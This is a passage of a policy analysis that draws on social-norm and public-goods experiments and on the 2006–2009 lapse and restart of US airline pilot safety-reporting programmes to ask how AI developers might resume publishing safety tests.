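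### Why participants set the penalty too high

When participants could choose how much others lost for a mismatch, they raised the penalty over time, even though a low penalty would have made change easier. Five of the six societies stayed with blue.

*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a shorter account of the work by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, describes how this happened. First, people who still preferred blue set high penalties. Then people who preferred green raised theirs too, to stop the costly mismatches that attempts to change were causing. By the time nearly everyone preferred green, the penalties were too high for anyone to start the change. People were especially likely to raise the penalty after losing a lot from a mismatch themselves. So people who would have gained from a change helped to prevent it, partly to avoid losses during the transition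 and partly, it seems, out of annoyance.

### Which interventions helped

The most successful interventions at the 43% threshold gave everyone the same information about what people preferred. In one condition, participants voted for their preferred colour in round 14, when a clear majority was likely to favour green. In the other, the instructions showed how preferences had shifted in other societies. Nine of the 12 societies in these two conditions changed, though the shorter account puts the number at ten. The poll seems more likely to have given participants a shared moment at which to expect others to switch than to have corrected a serious mistake, since they already knew roughly how preferences were shifting.

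Faster news about what others were doing, by contrast, reduced the number of attempts to start a change, probably because people who tried green could see at once that hardly anyone had followed. The researchers also tried offering a reward to the four people who had spent the most time on the colour that eventually won. Every society then produced a group of early movers, but only half of the societies changed, since the reward gave everyone else no extra reason to follow.

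The smaller societies, with ten members, most resemble an industry of a few firms. Each person's choice counted for more, and half of these societies changed. But they had the lowest average earnings of any condition, because the transition took longer. In all conditions, most early movers would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. They tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity, which suggests that they acted partly for reasons other than money. A company that answers to investors may find it harder to act for such reasons.

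### How large a committed minority must be

Early movers in these societies could give up. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when they don't. The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs looked at a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. Players earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only what they and their partner had typed, and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different one.

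In five groups the confederates made up at most 21% of the total, and all five kept the old name. On average, only 6% of the other players in these groups were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25% to 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the other players adopted the new name. One group that kept the old name had just one fewer confederate than a group that adopted the new one.

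In the researchers' model, players choose whichever name would have paid best in their last dozen or so encounters. Some players happen to meet several confederates in a short time, switch, and then help spread the new name. This is presumably why the minority in the model must be larger when people have longer memories, although it never needs to reach half of the group.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure, so two firms out of five may not be enough. In the earlier example, where each firm needed to see three rivals disclosing, two permanent disclosers would have changed nothing. Change was also easier in the experiment than it would be for firms, because the two names were equally good and the confederates were working for the researchers. The experiment shows that a committed minority can change a convention without first getting everyone's agreement, but not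 which firms would accept the losses of committing. It also shows that a convention can last on expectations alone, since players kept using the old name only because they expected their partners to use it.

### Misjudging what others approve of

Participants in the blue and green experiment knew that preferences had changed, but people outside the laboratory may not. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a study of 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands usually had the final say. The men attended in groups of 30 from the same area, and a typical participant knew half of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers paid the men for correctly guessing how many others in their group had agreed, and about three-quarters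 guessed too low.

The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number. At the end, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up to a job-matching service. About 32% of the men who had learned the true number chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. Three to five months later, wives of the informed men were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (about 16%, compared with 6%) and to have had an interview. The study was too small to show whether more of them had found work, and these later results relied on the men's own reports.

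The men could have exaggerated their own support to please the researchers. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a separate national survey using a method that let men express support without revealing their answer to any single question. The result was similar, with 80% in favour. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate others' support. Men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives guessed much less accurately than men who often did, so silence may sustain the mistake. In a 2010–11 survey, 77% of Saudi men were already in favour, which suggests that the mistake may have lasted for years.

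### Four causes of persistence, and how to recognise them in firms

These experiments point to four reasons why a bad norm can outlast its cause: the first to change is put at a disadvantage, people misjudge one another, the act has taken on a new meaning, or people punish those who break with the norm. Before looking for any of these, one has to check that the original cause is gone. If a firm still lacks the staff to write safety reports, that is enough to explain why it publishes none.

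*Costly first moves* kept the baseline societies on blue even though everybody knew preferences had changed. Among firms, the best evidence would come from comparing a firm that published unflattering test results alone with one that published similar results alongside its rivals. If only the first lost customers or attracted hostile coverage, it was penalized for going first. Firms deterred by that penalty should also readily accept a common date for resuming. If a firm still refuses when all its rivals have credibly agreed, something else is stopping it, perhaps the cost of the tests.

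*Wrong beliefs about others* are easy to test for in principle. A researcher could confidentially ask the people who decide on publication whether they think firms ought to publish, and how they think their counterparts at other firms would answer. A large gap between the guesses and the real answers would show that the beliefs were wrong. To test whether those beliefs affected conduct, the researcher would have to reveal the answers and see whether the firms that had underestimated support changed their conduct most. AI researchers may know one another's views fairly well, because they often move between companies and argue in public, but most of the men in Riyadh guessed wrong even about their neighbours.

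A *changed meaning of the act* should show in how people talk about it. Staff who once described a missing report as a failure would now describe it as an ordinary business decision. An internal budget that lists the penalty for not publishing as a routine expense would be stronger evidence. So would a firm that kept skipping reports after learning that its rivals had resumed publishing and approved of it. The excuses that Google and OpenAI gave in 2025 suggest that a missing report still counted as a failure. The weakened pause pledges are harder to interpret, because they could reflect either a new view of what a pause is for or just the disadvantage of pausing alone.

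*Penalties for breaking with the bad norm* are deliberate, unlike the ordinary disadvantages of going first. For example, an industry association might exclude a firm for publishing, or business partners might drop it. One way to tell the two apart is to look at a firm that published good results. Bad results can hurt a firm even if nobody wants to punish it for publishing, but if a firm with good results also suffers, people are probably objecting to the disclosure itself. If managers who privately favoured disclosure joined in the punishment, as the students who preferred green did, that would be further evidence. The 2025 disputes over AI safety reports show little sign of such penalties, since critics mostly attacked companies for publishing too little or too late. A developer that paused alone might lose customers to its rivals even if every rival admired the decision, so that loss would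 be a disadvantage of going first rather than a penalty.

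## Experiments that revived cooperation in small groups

Cooperation in small laboratory groups usually declines, and researchers have tried to revive it in several ways. They have restarted the game, explained the decline to the players, let a leader write to the group, paid a temporary bonus and allowed members to punish one another. Some of these remedies worked for only a few rounds, while others worked until the experiment ended.

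### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use the public goods game, which Kölle and Quercia and Fischbacher and Gächter also used. Andreoni and Croson (2008), in *Partners versus Strangers*, give its general form. In a group of *n*, a player *i* who puts *g*ᵢ of their *m* tokens into the common pot earns

*P*ᵢ = (*m* − *g*ᵢ) + *α* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)

Here *α* is the amount every player receives for each token in the pot. It is less than 1, but *n* times *α* is more than 1, so a player earns more by keeping a token even though the group earns more if the player contributes it.

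Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, used groups of five, with an *α* of 0.5 and 50 tokens per player, each worth one cent. If all five players give everything, the pot holds 250 tokens and each player earns 125 cents. If one player keeps everything while the others give everything, that player earns 50 + 100 = 150 cents and the others earn 100 each. If nobody gives anything, each player earns 50 cents. Keeping all 50 tokens therefore gains a player 25 cents whatever the others do, but if all five do it, each earns 75 cents less than if everyone had given everything.

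A firm that publishes safety tests faces a similar choice if it pays the whole cost while its rivals and the public get much of the benefit.

### Starting again

Andreoni had 30 students play ten rounds in fixed groups, and their average contribution fell from 24.1 tokens to 5.8. Contributions may have fallen because the students needed time to learn that keeping tokens paid better. To test this, he told 15 of them after the tenth round that there was time for another ten rounds with the same group. If learning alone explained the decline, this news should not have changed their contributions. But their average contribution in round 11 was just 0.2 tokens below its round 1 level, and six of the 15 gave the same amount as in round 1. This is the restart effect, a temporary rise in cooperation when a group whose cooperation has decayed is told that play begins again.

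Andreoni's budget allowed only three of the extra rounds, so he could not show how long the effect would last. Rachel Croson repeated the experiment with groups of four in *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996) and ran all ten extra rounds. Contributions in fixed groups jumped at the restart, then declined again and finished lower than at the end of the first ten rounds.

A restart helps much less when people will not stay in the same group. Andreoni also restarted the game for 20 students whose groups changed every round. Their average contribution rose from 9.9 to 14.5 tokens but fell to 5.3 two rounds later. Croson likewise found a larger effect in fixed groups.

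Chaudhuri (2018), in *Belief Heterogeneity and the Restart Effect in a Public Goods Game*, restarted play twice with 188 participants, who had ten tokens each per round. He also asked some of them to predict what the others would give. The fixed groups gave these averages:

| Fixed groups | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 11 (first restart) | Round 15 | Round 16 (second restart) | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
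| Players not asked for predictions | 5.5 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Players asked for predictions | 4.7 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

The restart announcement seems to have worked by making players more optimistic about one another, since the payoffs did not change. In fixed groups, players expected the others to give 3.4 tokens on average in round 10, before the restart, and 4.3 in round 11. In groups that changed every round, this expectation stayed at about 3.8, and contributions did not rise significantly. Optimism fades if players then give a little less than they expect from others, as most conditional cooperators do.

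Players who made predictions gave much less over the whole game than players who did not, perhaps because thinking about what others would do made them more cautious. The second restart still raised contributions in both kinds of fixed group, so restarts do not seem to stop working straight away.

On this evidence, a summit where AI developers renew old promises might bring a similar burst of compliance, but the burst would probably fade unless something else changed as well.

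### Expert advice and a leader's message

In an experiment at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, published in 2016, researchers looked for a way to make the effect of a restart last. They put 208 participants, mostly students, into 52 fixed groups of four and made one randomly chosen member of each group its leader. In every round the leader contributed first, and the three followers saw the amount before choosing their own. Each player had 40 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned half a token to everyone in the group.

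The groups played 36 rounds in three parts of 12, and they knew from the start that there would be three parts. Nothing special happened in the first part. Before both the second and third parts, some groups heard only that they would continue with the same members and rules.

Others also read an expert explanation, based on Fischbacher and Gächter's work, that contributions usually fall because people give somewhat less than others do. The text advised followers to give at least as much as their leader. In a third set of groups, the leader could write whatever they liked to the followers, who could not reply. The remaining groups got both the expert text and a message from their leader.

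| Average contribution out of 40 | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart alone | 19.3 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| Expert explanation and advice | 17.9 | 18.5 | 17.1 |
| Leader's message | 19.6 | 26.6 | 29.3 |
| Both | 21.9 | 27.5 | 26.1 |

The expert text correctly explained the players' problem and offered a sensible way to avoid it, but it increased cooperation only briefly. Contributions rose by 18.1 tokens between rounds 12 and 13, about as much as after a leader's message (18.8) and far more than after a restart alone (7.0). They then fell so quickly that the average for the whole part was almost the same as with a restart alone.

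Contributions also declined during the 12 rounds after the leader's first message, but they stayed higher on average. After the second message, they hardly fell until the last two rounds. Adding the expert text to the message did not help. In the third part, groups that received both gave slightly less than groups that received only the message, but the difference was not statistically significant.

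Only 12 groups received the leader's message alone, and groups varied widely. In both later parts, these 12 gave significantly more than groups that had only a restart or only the expert text. They also improved clearly more between the first two parts than groups with only a restart, but their larger improvement over groups with only the expert text could have been due to chance.

### Setting an example was not enough

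Leaders generally gave more than their followers, whether or not they could send a message. With a restart alone, followers' average contribution fell from 18.4 tokens to 16.9 and then 13.9 over the three parts, even though their leaders kept giving about 22.

In groups with messages, the leaders' average contribution rose from 23.3 tokens to 28.1 and then 30.6, and the followers' from 18.4 to 26.0 and then 28.9. The improvement came mainly from followers, who started to match their leader much more closely, narrowing the gap from about 5 tokens to less than 2. But followers always saw the leader's contribution before choosing their own, so the experiment cannot show whether a message would work if the leader did not act on it.

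Ten of the 12 leaders who could write a message without the expert text suggested in the first message how much to contribute, though only five suggested giving everything. Nine pointed out that everyone would benefit, seven asked followers to match others' contributions, and six appealed to fairness. Three complained about past contributions. Five threatened to respond to low contributions by matching them in the next round or by refusing to cooperate from then on.

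In their second message, half of these leaders praised their group. Among leaders whose groups had also read the expert text, only two of 12 did so, although their groups had contributed about as much in the second part. Those leaders also appealed to fairness less often. The researchers suggest that the expert text may have made leaders' messages less personal, which could explain why the combination did no better. However, there were too few messages to test which kinds worked best.

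A message from inside the group may also persuade people for reasons largely unrelated to its wording. The leader could refer to what the group had done, and followers could check within minutes whether the leader meant it. An AI developer that called on its rivals to resume publishing safety tests, and published its own first, would be acting like that leader. An outside report explaining why disclosure had declined would be more like the expert text.

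### Groups held back by their weakest member

In the public goods game, every contribution helps a little even if others give nothing. Sometimes one person's failure can waste everybody else's effort. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied this with students in Barcelona and Cleveland, who played in fixed groups of four. Each chose an effort level of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, and earned

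200 − 5 × (own effort) + *B* × (lowest effort in the group)

where *B* is a bonus rate that the experimenters set. At a bonus rate of 6, everyone earns 200 if all choose 0, and everyone earns 240 if all choose 40. But a player who moves from 0 to 10 alone earns only 150. If all four move to 10 together, each earns 210. A player starting from 0 thus risks 50 to gain 10, and would need to be about 94% sure of each of the other three for the move to be worthwhile.

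After ten rounds with this bonus rate, 45 of the 58 groups had at least one member choosing 0. The experimenters then raised the rate to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 groups for the next ten rounds. At a rate of 14, the gain from moving to 10 together was 90 instead of 10, and a player needed to be only about 71% sure of each of the others. (The working paper gives 76%, but that does not follow from its own payoffs.)

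The bonus helped many groups, but far from all. Of the 38 groups whose lowest effort was 0 when the bonus rose, 15 had every member at the full effort of 40 ten rounds later, while 11 still had a lowest effort of 0. Surprisingly, larger increases worked no better. At a bonus rate of 14, seven of 24 groups reached full effort, compared with eight of the 14 groups at the two lower rates.

Brandts and Cooper argue that the bonus increase mattered mainly as a signal to everyone of when to try again. Almost everyone raised their effort a little in response. The groups that recovered tended to have several members who immediately raised their effort a lot, although this relationship just missed statistical significance.

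A pause alone was not enough, however. In the remaining ten groups, the experimenters paused at the same point but left the bonus rate at 6. Average effort rose from 9 to about 16, a restart effect, but soon fell back to its earlier level, and the lowest effort did not improve. When these groups received the higher bonus ten rounds later, they did slightly worse than the groups that had received it earlier. Members who tried a higher effort gave up sooner when others did not follow.

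### What happened when the bonus ended

The experimenters later cut the bonus rate in 19 of the groups that had been on 14. When they cut it to 10, the average of the groups' lowest efforts rose. When they returned it to 6, this average fell sharply but remained above its level in the first ten rounds.

Ten groups went back to 6, and eight of them had cooperation to lose. In two of the eight, every member's effort stayed at 40 throughout. In the other six, at least one member cut their effort immediately. Two of these groups recovered because the other members maintained their effort until those who had cut theirs raised it again. In the other four, another member responded by cutting their effort too, and the group settled at a lower level.

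In the abstract of the published article, Brandts and Cooper say that reducing the incentives had "little effect on behavior". That fits the partial cut but understates the effect of the full one, after which half of the groups with gains lost some or all of them. Still, a temporary incentive had lasting benefits in several groups, whereas a temporary fine at the Haifa day-care centres had done lasting harm.

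The difference between the two games helps explain why the bonus's effect could last longer than a restart's. In Brandts and Cooper's game, the hard part is getting everyone to choose 40 together. Once they do, nobody gains by choosing less, even at the original bonus rate. In the public goods game, each player can always gain by giving less, even when everyone else gives everything.

A temporary incentive is therefore most promising for a practice that firms would want to continue as long as the others did. If customers would distrust the only developer without a safety report, subsidizing the first year of reports might be enough. But if a developer would save money by skipping reports even when every rival published one, it would probably stop publishing them soon after the subsidy ended. A joint pause in development resembles the weakest-member game in that a single developer that carries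 on can undo much of what the others achieve. But that developer may also profit from carrying on, which a low-effort player in the experiment did not.

### Letting members punish one another

In another version of the public goods game, players see what each group member contributed and can then pay to reduce that member's earnings. Taking three tokens from someone else typically costs one token. A player who cared only about money would never do this in the last round, since it could bring no later benefit. Yet many people do punish free riders, and Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2000 that this punishment can sustain contributions that would otherwise decline.

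*Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2010), a survey of the research, reports that later experiments often found the same. It also reports that expressing disapproval, giving advice, and grouping cooperative people together have sustained contributions. Expressing disapproval at least does not directly destroy anyone's earnings.

Players can also punish the wrong people. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter compared several societies and found that some players punished others who had contributed more than they did. This "antisocial punishment" discourages the cooperation that a recovery needs. It resembles the high penalties that helped keep some of the blue and green societies on a colour most members no longer preferred.

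Punishment is costly even when people aim it well. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017), in *The effects of punishment in dynamic public-good games*, note that in most studies these costs left players who could punish poorer on average than players who could not, although one longer experiment found otherwise. In their own experiment, players could contribute only what they had at the end of the previous round, so punishing someone also reduced what that person could contribute later.

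One experiment compared nine groups that could punish with nine that could not. After 20 rounds, the groups with punishment were not significantly richer. Where players punished low contributors heavily in the first round, those punished often retaliated and the group did badly. Groups that let free riding go unpunished also did badly. The successful groups punished sparingly, and the members they punished did not retaliate. Because only nine groups could punish, this pattern is only suggestive. Still, a fine could plausibly leave an AI company with less to spend on safety tests.

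### People punish less when fewer others cooperate

*Conditional punishment* (Li, Molleman and van Dolder, 2020) tested whether punishment depends on what other people do. Its 999 participants each played a single prisoner's dilemma with a partner, and could then spend up to ten points to punish a partner who defected. Each point spent took three from the partner. Participants said in advance how much they would punish, depending on how a separate group had behaved. About half saw different levels of cooperation in that group, and the rest saw different levels of punishment. The separate group's behaviour did not affect anybody's earnings from the game.

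Overall, people punished defectors more when others cooperated more, and also when others punished more. But many never punished, and some punished by the same amount whatever others did. Among those whose punishment rose with cooperation, the average punishment rose from 1.6 points when almost nobody else cooperated to 6.3 when almost everybody did. Among those who punished more when others punished more, it rose from 0.8 points to 6.5.

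This implies that sanctions weaken when a group most needs them. Firms may harshly criticise a broken promise when only one in five breaks it, but many may no longer think criticism is worth the trouble once four in five do. This is an inference, because the experiment measured punishment of a defecting partner at different levels of cooperation and did not follow a group as its cooperation collapsed. The inference fits the traffic-light experiments, where seeing others break the rule made people judge violations less severely.

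Li and colleagues themselves draw a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, people cooperate if they believe that more than half of the population would punish them for defecting. Some people always punish defectors, some do so only if more than half of the others cooperate or punish, and the rest never do. People occasionally make mistakes, which can move the population from one state to another. Over a long enough time, a large population will mostly cooperate if

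(share who always punish) + ½ × (share who punish conditionally) > ½

Suppose that in the model 30% of people always punish, 50% punish conditionally and 20% never do. The total is 55%, so cooperation eventually prevails. But if everyone starts by defecting, only the 30% punish, which is too few to make anyone cooperate or to bring in the conditional punishers. Nothing changes until enough people happen to act out of character at about the same time, which may not happen soon.

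Cooperation would revive sooner if more people punished regardless of what others do. In an industry, journalists, customers or a regulator might do this, because they can keep criticising a firm even when its rivals start behaving in the same way. The results also suggest that it is better to respond to lapses early, while most firms still comply and their disapproval is strong. Rockenbach and Wolff's experiment is a reason to keep that early response mild. Punishment between rival firms raises a separate problem, since a firm may use it to hurt a competitor or avoid it for fear of retaliation.

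### What student groups can show about firms

The experiments can separate causes that occur together in an industry. The leader's message changed nobody's payoffs, yet average contributions rose by half between the first part and the last, so the same people with the same incentives could sustain very different levels of cooperation. Firms that have stopped publishing safety tests might therefore be able to resume without a change in their costs, although the experiments don't show how likely that is.

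The numbers from these experiments carry over much less well to AI companies. Participants in the leadership experiment earned about €20 for two and a half hours, and Brandts and Cooper's students earned similar amounts. A decision at a large AI company can be worth billions of dollars, and it usually involves executives, lawyers and investors who may disagree. Safety staff might welcome a rival's appeal but lack the authority to act on it.

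Some of the cooperation in these games may also come from misunderstanding. Andreoni and Croson describe a 1995 experiment in which Andreoni paid some players according to how their earnings ranked against other players'. This removed most of the reason to be generous, because helping others could only lower one's own rank. He concluded that at least a third of ordinary contributions came from confusion about the incentives, and at least 43% from a taste for cooperation. AI companies are unlikely to be confused about whether publishing costs them money. When they compete for the same customers, staff and investors, their situation also looks more like the ranked players', so a taste for cooperation may have less effect on them too.

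The leaders also had an unusual advantage, because everybody knew who they were and they were not trying to take business from the followers. If one AI developer appointed itself leader, its rivals might suspect it of asking them to slow down for its own benefit.

Brandts and Cooper had Continental Airlines in mind when they designed their game. The airline improved its punctuality in the mid-1990s with a bonus scheme that covered employees across the whole company, so each group of workers could expect the others to make an effort too. Continental could pay all of these workers and gained from the result. But rival AI developers have no common employer, so a government, a group of customers or the developers themselves would have to agree to pay for a similar incentive.

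## Four US airlines that stopped and restarted pilot incident reporting, 2006 to 2009

Between December 2006 and December 2008, pilots at Delta, American, Comair and US Airways stopped taking part in a programme that let them report their own mistakes without fear of punishment. All four airlines and their pilots' unions later agreed to restart it. These were real companies with a lot at stake, unlike the student groups in the experiments. But each lapse began as a dispute between one airline and its pilots, which limits what the case can show about rival AI developers.

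### How a report leads to a correction

American Airlines started the first Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in 1994. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, issued guidance for other airlines three years later. An updated version, *Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAP)* (2000), says the purpose is to collect safety data that "would otherwise be unobtainable". For example, if two pilots miss an item on a checklist and still land safely, nobody else may ever find out.

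*FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, describes the reporting procedure. A pilot files a report with the airline's ASAP manager, normally within 24 hours. The manager passes it to an event review committee, whose members come from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA. They decide together whether to accept the report and how to prevent the mistake from recurring. If they can't agree about an apparent rule violation, the FAA's member decides. The committee should reject reports involving crime, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification or "intentional disregard for safety".

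Once the committee accepts a report, the pilot's treatment depends on whether there is other evidence of the event. If there is none, the FAA takes no action. If there is, the FAA sends a warning notice or a letter of correction, and the airline may require measures such as extra training. In both cases, the airline may not use the report to discipline the pilot. But airlines and pilots disagreed about whether an airline could punish a pilot using evidence it had found independently.

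The airline, the union and the FAA set up each programme by signing an agreement. According to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009), the agreement expired after two years unless all three accepted the terms for continuing. This rule dated from the 1990s, when ASAP was an experiment, and was still in place at the end of 2008, when the FAA counted nearly 170 programmes at more than 70 operators, including some for mechanics, dispatchers or flight attendants.

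### Four disputes about discipline

Delta's pilots were the first to leave the reporting program, in December 2006. (Alan Levin's *Three airlines drop self-reporting safety program* (2008), in USA Today, gives the date as November.) Their union objected that Delta was ordering pilots who had filed reports to undergo additional corrective action, such as check rides, in which an instructor tests a pilot's flying. Delta's managers told the Office of Inspector General that the union wanted a "hands-off" policy once a pilot had filed a report, and that the union thought the airline should not even interview the pilot.

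American's programme ended in October 2008, while the airline and its pilots were negotiating a contract. The union wanted to limit American's power to discipline pilots for reported events that the airline had also learned about in another way. NBC DFW reported a union official as saying that pilots would not accept "any process that labels our pilots as reckless". An American spokesman replied that the company had wanted to keep the existing terms but the union had refused to extend them. The union's safety chief, Mike Michaelis, blamed a lack of trust.

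The pilots' incident reporting programme at Comair, a regional airline owned by Delta, lapsed in the same month. The auditors attribute this lapse, like the others, to disagreement over how the airline treated pilots who had reported incidents.

US Airways followed in December. Its pilots' union claimed that management had insisted on "diluting" the immunity provisions, according to Defense Daily, and that repeated extensions of the old agreement had produced no progress. The union's spokesman, James Ray, gave a somewhat different account in Cranky Flier's blog post *US Airways Pilots End ASAP Participation*, saying that US Airways had not disciplined any pilot over an ASAP report, but that it "would just be a matter of time". The airline told the blogger that it did not want any changes to the programme.

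Ray was worried about events that two people report differently. If he hit a baggage cart with his wingtip and reported it, he would be protected. But if a baggage handler reported that he had been taxiing recklessly fast, the airline could use the handler's report against him. Cranky Flier pointed out that withdrawing did not solve this problem, since the handler could still file a report, and that pilots would lose their protection whenever nobody else had seen the mistake. Ray also said the union hoped to gain "some leverage" by leaving, which seems to explain the withdrawal better than the baggage-cart problem alone.

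All the airlines and unions said they supported ASAP. They disagreed about how the other side would behave, so the dispute involved what Bicchieri calls empirical expectations. Pilots had to expect that managers would not punish them, and at US Airways pilots stopped expecting this before any of them had been punished for a report.

### The court ruling on Comair's reports

Lawsuits also threatened the confidentiality of ASAP reports. On 27 August 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. Plaintiffs in the lawsuits that followed asked for Comair's ASAP reports, and on 19 February 2008 a federal district court ruled that the airline had to hand them over.

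The law firm Holland & Knight summarizes the court's reasoning in *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008). Comair admitted that Congress had never specifically protected ASAP reports from use in court. It relied instead on a law that restricts the release of voluntarily submitted safety information to the public. The court found that giving the reports to plaintiffs under a confidentiality order was not a release to the general public, and that FAA regulations allowed disclosure when a court ordered it. Comair warned that ASAP would "wither and die" without protection, and the court replied that Comair should take that argument to Congress or the FAA.

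ASAP did not decline in the following year. In January 2009 American started a programme for more than 18,000 flight attendants. Comair's programme lapsed eight months after the ruling, but the auditors attribute this to the dispute over discipline rather than to the ruling. The number of programmes is still a crude measure of the damage, because employees who fear that a lawyer may read their reports can keep filing them but leave out the most useful details, and outsiders would be unable to tell.

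The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, wanted Congress to protect ASAP reports in a similar way to cockpit voice recordings. The foundation and others estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary reporting would disappear if people who reported faced prosecution and penalties. The estimate comes from supporters of legal protection, and it concerns punishment, which deters people more than having their reports handed over confidentially in a civil lawsuit.

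### How the programmes came back

By late 2008 both sides were under public pressure. In October, *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008) quoted the foundation's president, William Voss, as saying that nobody should allow safety to become "a bargaining chip". Robert Sturgell, the acting head of the FAA, called the withdrawals "disheartening". On 19 December the NTSB (2008), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, urged all parties to reinstate the programmes.

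Sturgell also tried to help settle the disputes. In a 9 January 2009 interview, he said that one or more of the airlines could rejoin that month and that Delta was closest, according to eTurboNews' *Delta says it rejoins US airline safety program*. Delta, its pilots' union and the FAA announced an agreement on 28 January.

Delta merged with Northwest Airlines in October 2008, and Northwest already had an ASAP for its pilots. According to *Delta Reinstates Pilot Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), the company's press release, Delta's revised programme "mirrors" Northwest's. Delta's managers and pilots had failed to agree on terms for almost two years before the merger, but agreed about three months after it.

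The merger probably helped in two ways. Northwest's agreement was already working, so neither side at Delta had to accept terms drafted by the other. And without a deal, only some of the merged company's pilots would have had protection for their reports. The merger may also have helped for reasons unrelated to the agreement, such as a wish to start well with the combined workforce.

The FAA used Delta's return to put pressure on the others. In its press release, it urged US Airways, American and their unions to settle. Ray LaHood, the new transportation secretary, said he hoped that other carriers would "follow Delta's lead".

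US Airways and its pilots restarted their incident reporting programme in March 2009, after a lapse of about three months (Flight Safety Foundation, *Foundation Praises US Airways for Reinstating Safety Program*, 23 March 2009). It is unclear whether the pilots won the stronger immunity they had wanted, so we can't tell whether withdrawing gave them the leverage they hoped for.

American and its union reached an agreement that same month. In a memo quoted by FlightGlobal, the union said "a concerted effort to revive the programme" had begun only the week before, at about the time US Airways settled. The union presented the deal as giving pilots the protections they needed and the airline the "programme fundamentals" it required. Because the two sides agreed after roughly a week of serious effort, following five months without a programme, the terms themselves were probably not the main obstacle.

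On 27 March the Flight Safety Foundation (2009) welcomed American's programme as "the last big program" to come back, though the agreement still needed the FAA's approval. In an audit published in mid-May, the inspector general described American as still re-establishing its programme.

Comair seems to have taken the longest to restart its pilots' programme. The audit listed the programme as discontinued and did not mention a return, though it did for the programmes at US Airways and American. Comair and its pilots eventually agreed to reinstate it, according to BioSpace's *Comair Reinstates Safety Program*. The Comair mechanics' separate programme had also stopped, and their union agreed to restore it only in late 2010, as AIN's *Comair Mechanics Reinstate Asap* (2010) reported.

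| Airline | Pilots' programme lapsed | Agreement to restart | Known change in terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | December 2006 | 28 January 2009 | Modelled on Northwest's programme |
| American | October 2008 | By 27 March 2009 | New agreement, details unclear |
| Comair | October 2008 | Probably after mid-May 2009 | Unclear |
| US Airways | December 2008 | By 23 March 2009 | Unclear |

Voss gave the FAA credit for keeping the issue "on the front burner", and the audit says Delta returned at the FAA's urging. But the FAA had been a party to Delta's programme all along, and Delta still went without one for two years. The disputes moved faster once several large airlines had dropped out and the lapses had become national news. The evidence doesn't show how much of the recovery was due to that publicity, the FAA's mediation or the example of the airlines that settled first.

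### What the auditors found

The inspector general's audit mainly examined whether ASAP was too lenient. It began with the death of a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, in January 2006, while two pilots were running an engine so that he could find an oil leak. The pilots filed ASAP reports within a day, and the committee accepted them. The FAA's committee member had once been a pilot for the same airline. An FAA inspector complained, believing that the pilots had intentionally disregarded safety. The pilots received warning letters, and the FAA's investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty for the airline.

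The Office of Inspector General wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from ASAP, since investigators find out about them anyway. The FAA refused, arguing that pilots might be more candid in an ASAP report than in an interview with investigators. The Inspector General's office replied that professionals have a duty to be candid with federal investigators. They do, but that doesn't guarantee they will be, which is much of the reason for having ASAP.

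The auditors also warned that some people saw ASAP as an amnesty, but their survey evidence for this is limited. In its annual reviews, the FAA asked review committee members whether people outside the committee saw the process as a "get out of jail free" giveaway. Five of 10 respondents said yes in fiscal year 2005, two of 12 in 2006 and one of four in 2007.

The auditors made eight recommendations, and the FAA accepted seven in full and one in part. It agreed, for example, to state more clearly that pilots who report may still face administrative action by the FAA and corrective action by their airline. The pilots' unions had objected to some corrective action of this kind, so the audit moved the programme away from what they wanted. A reporting programme has to be lenient enough for employees to use it and strict enough for the public and the regulator to tolerate it.

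The signed agreements that restarted the programs are well documented, but public evidence does not show whether pilots reported as much after the lapses as before. The airlines kept the reports, the auditors could not get access to them, and the FAA had no national totals. The audit mentions 310 reports in a single quarter at one unnamed airline, which led to three safety improvements. Pilots who had spent months hearing that management would misuse their reports may have taken a while to start filing them again.

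During the lapses, pilots could still report incidents to a confidential system run by NASA. The system removes identifying details and issues safety alerts, but it does not bring an airline, its union and the FAA together to fix a particular problem.

### Renewal as a weak point

The renewal rule let each party block renewal every two years by not signing. A disagreement about pay could therefore hold up a safety programme that both the airline and the union said they wanted. Voss complained that ASAP "can be turned off if anything goes wrong". Billy Nolen, a safety manager at American, told AeroSafety World that without the rule, problems "probably would not have come up".

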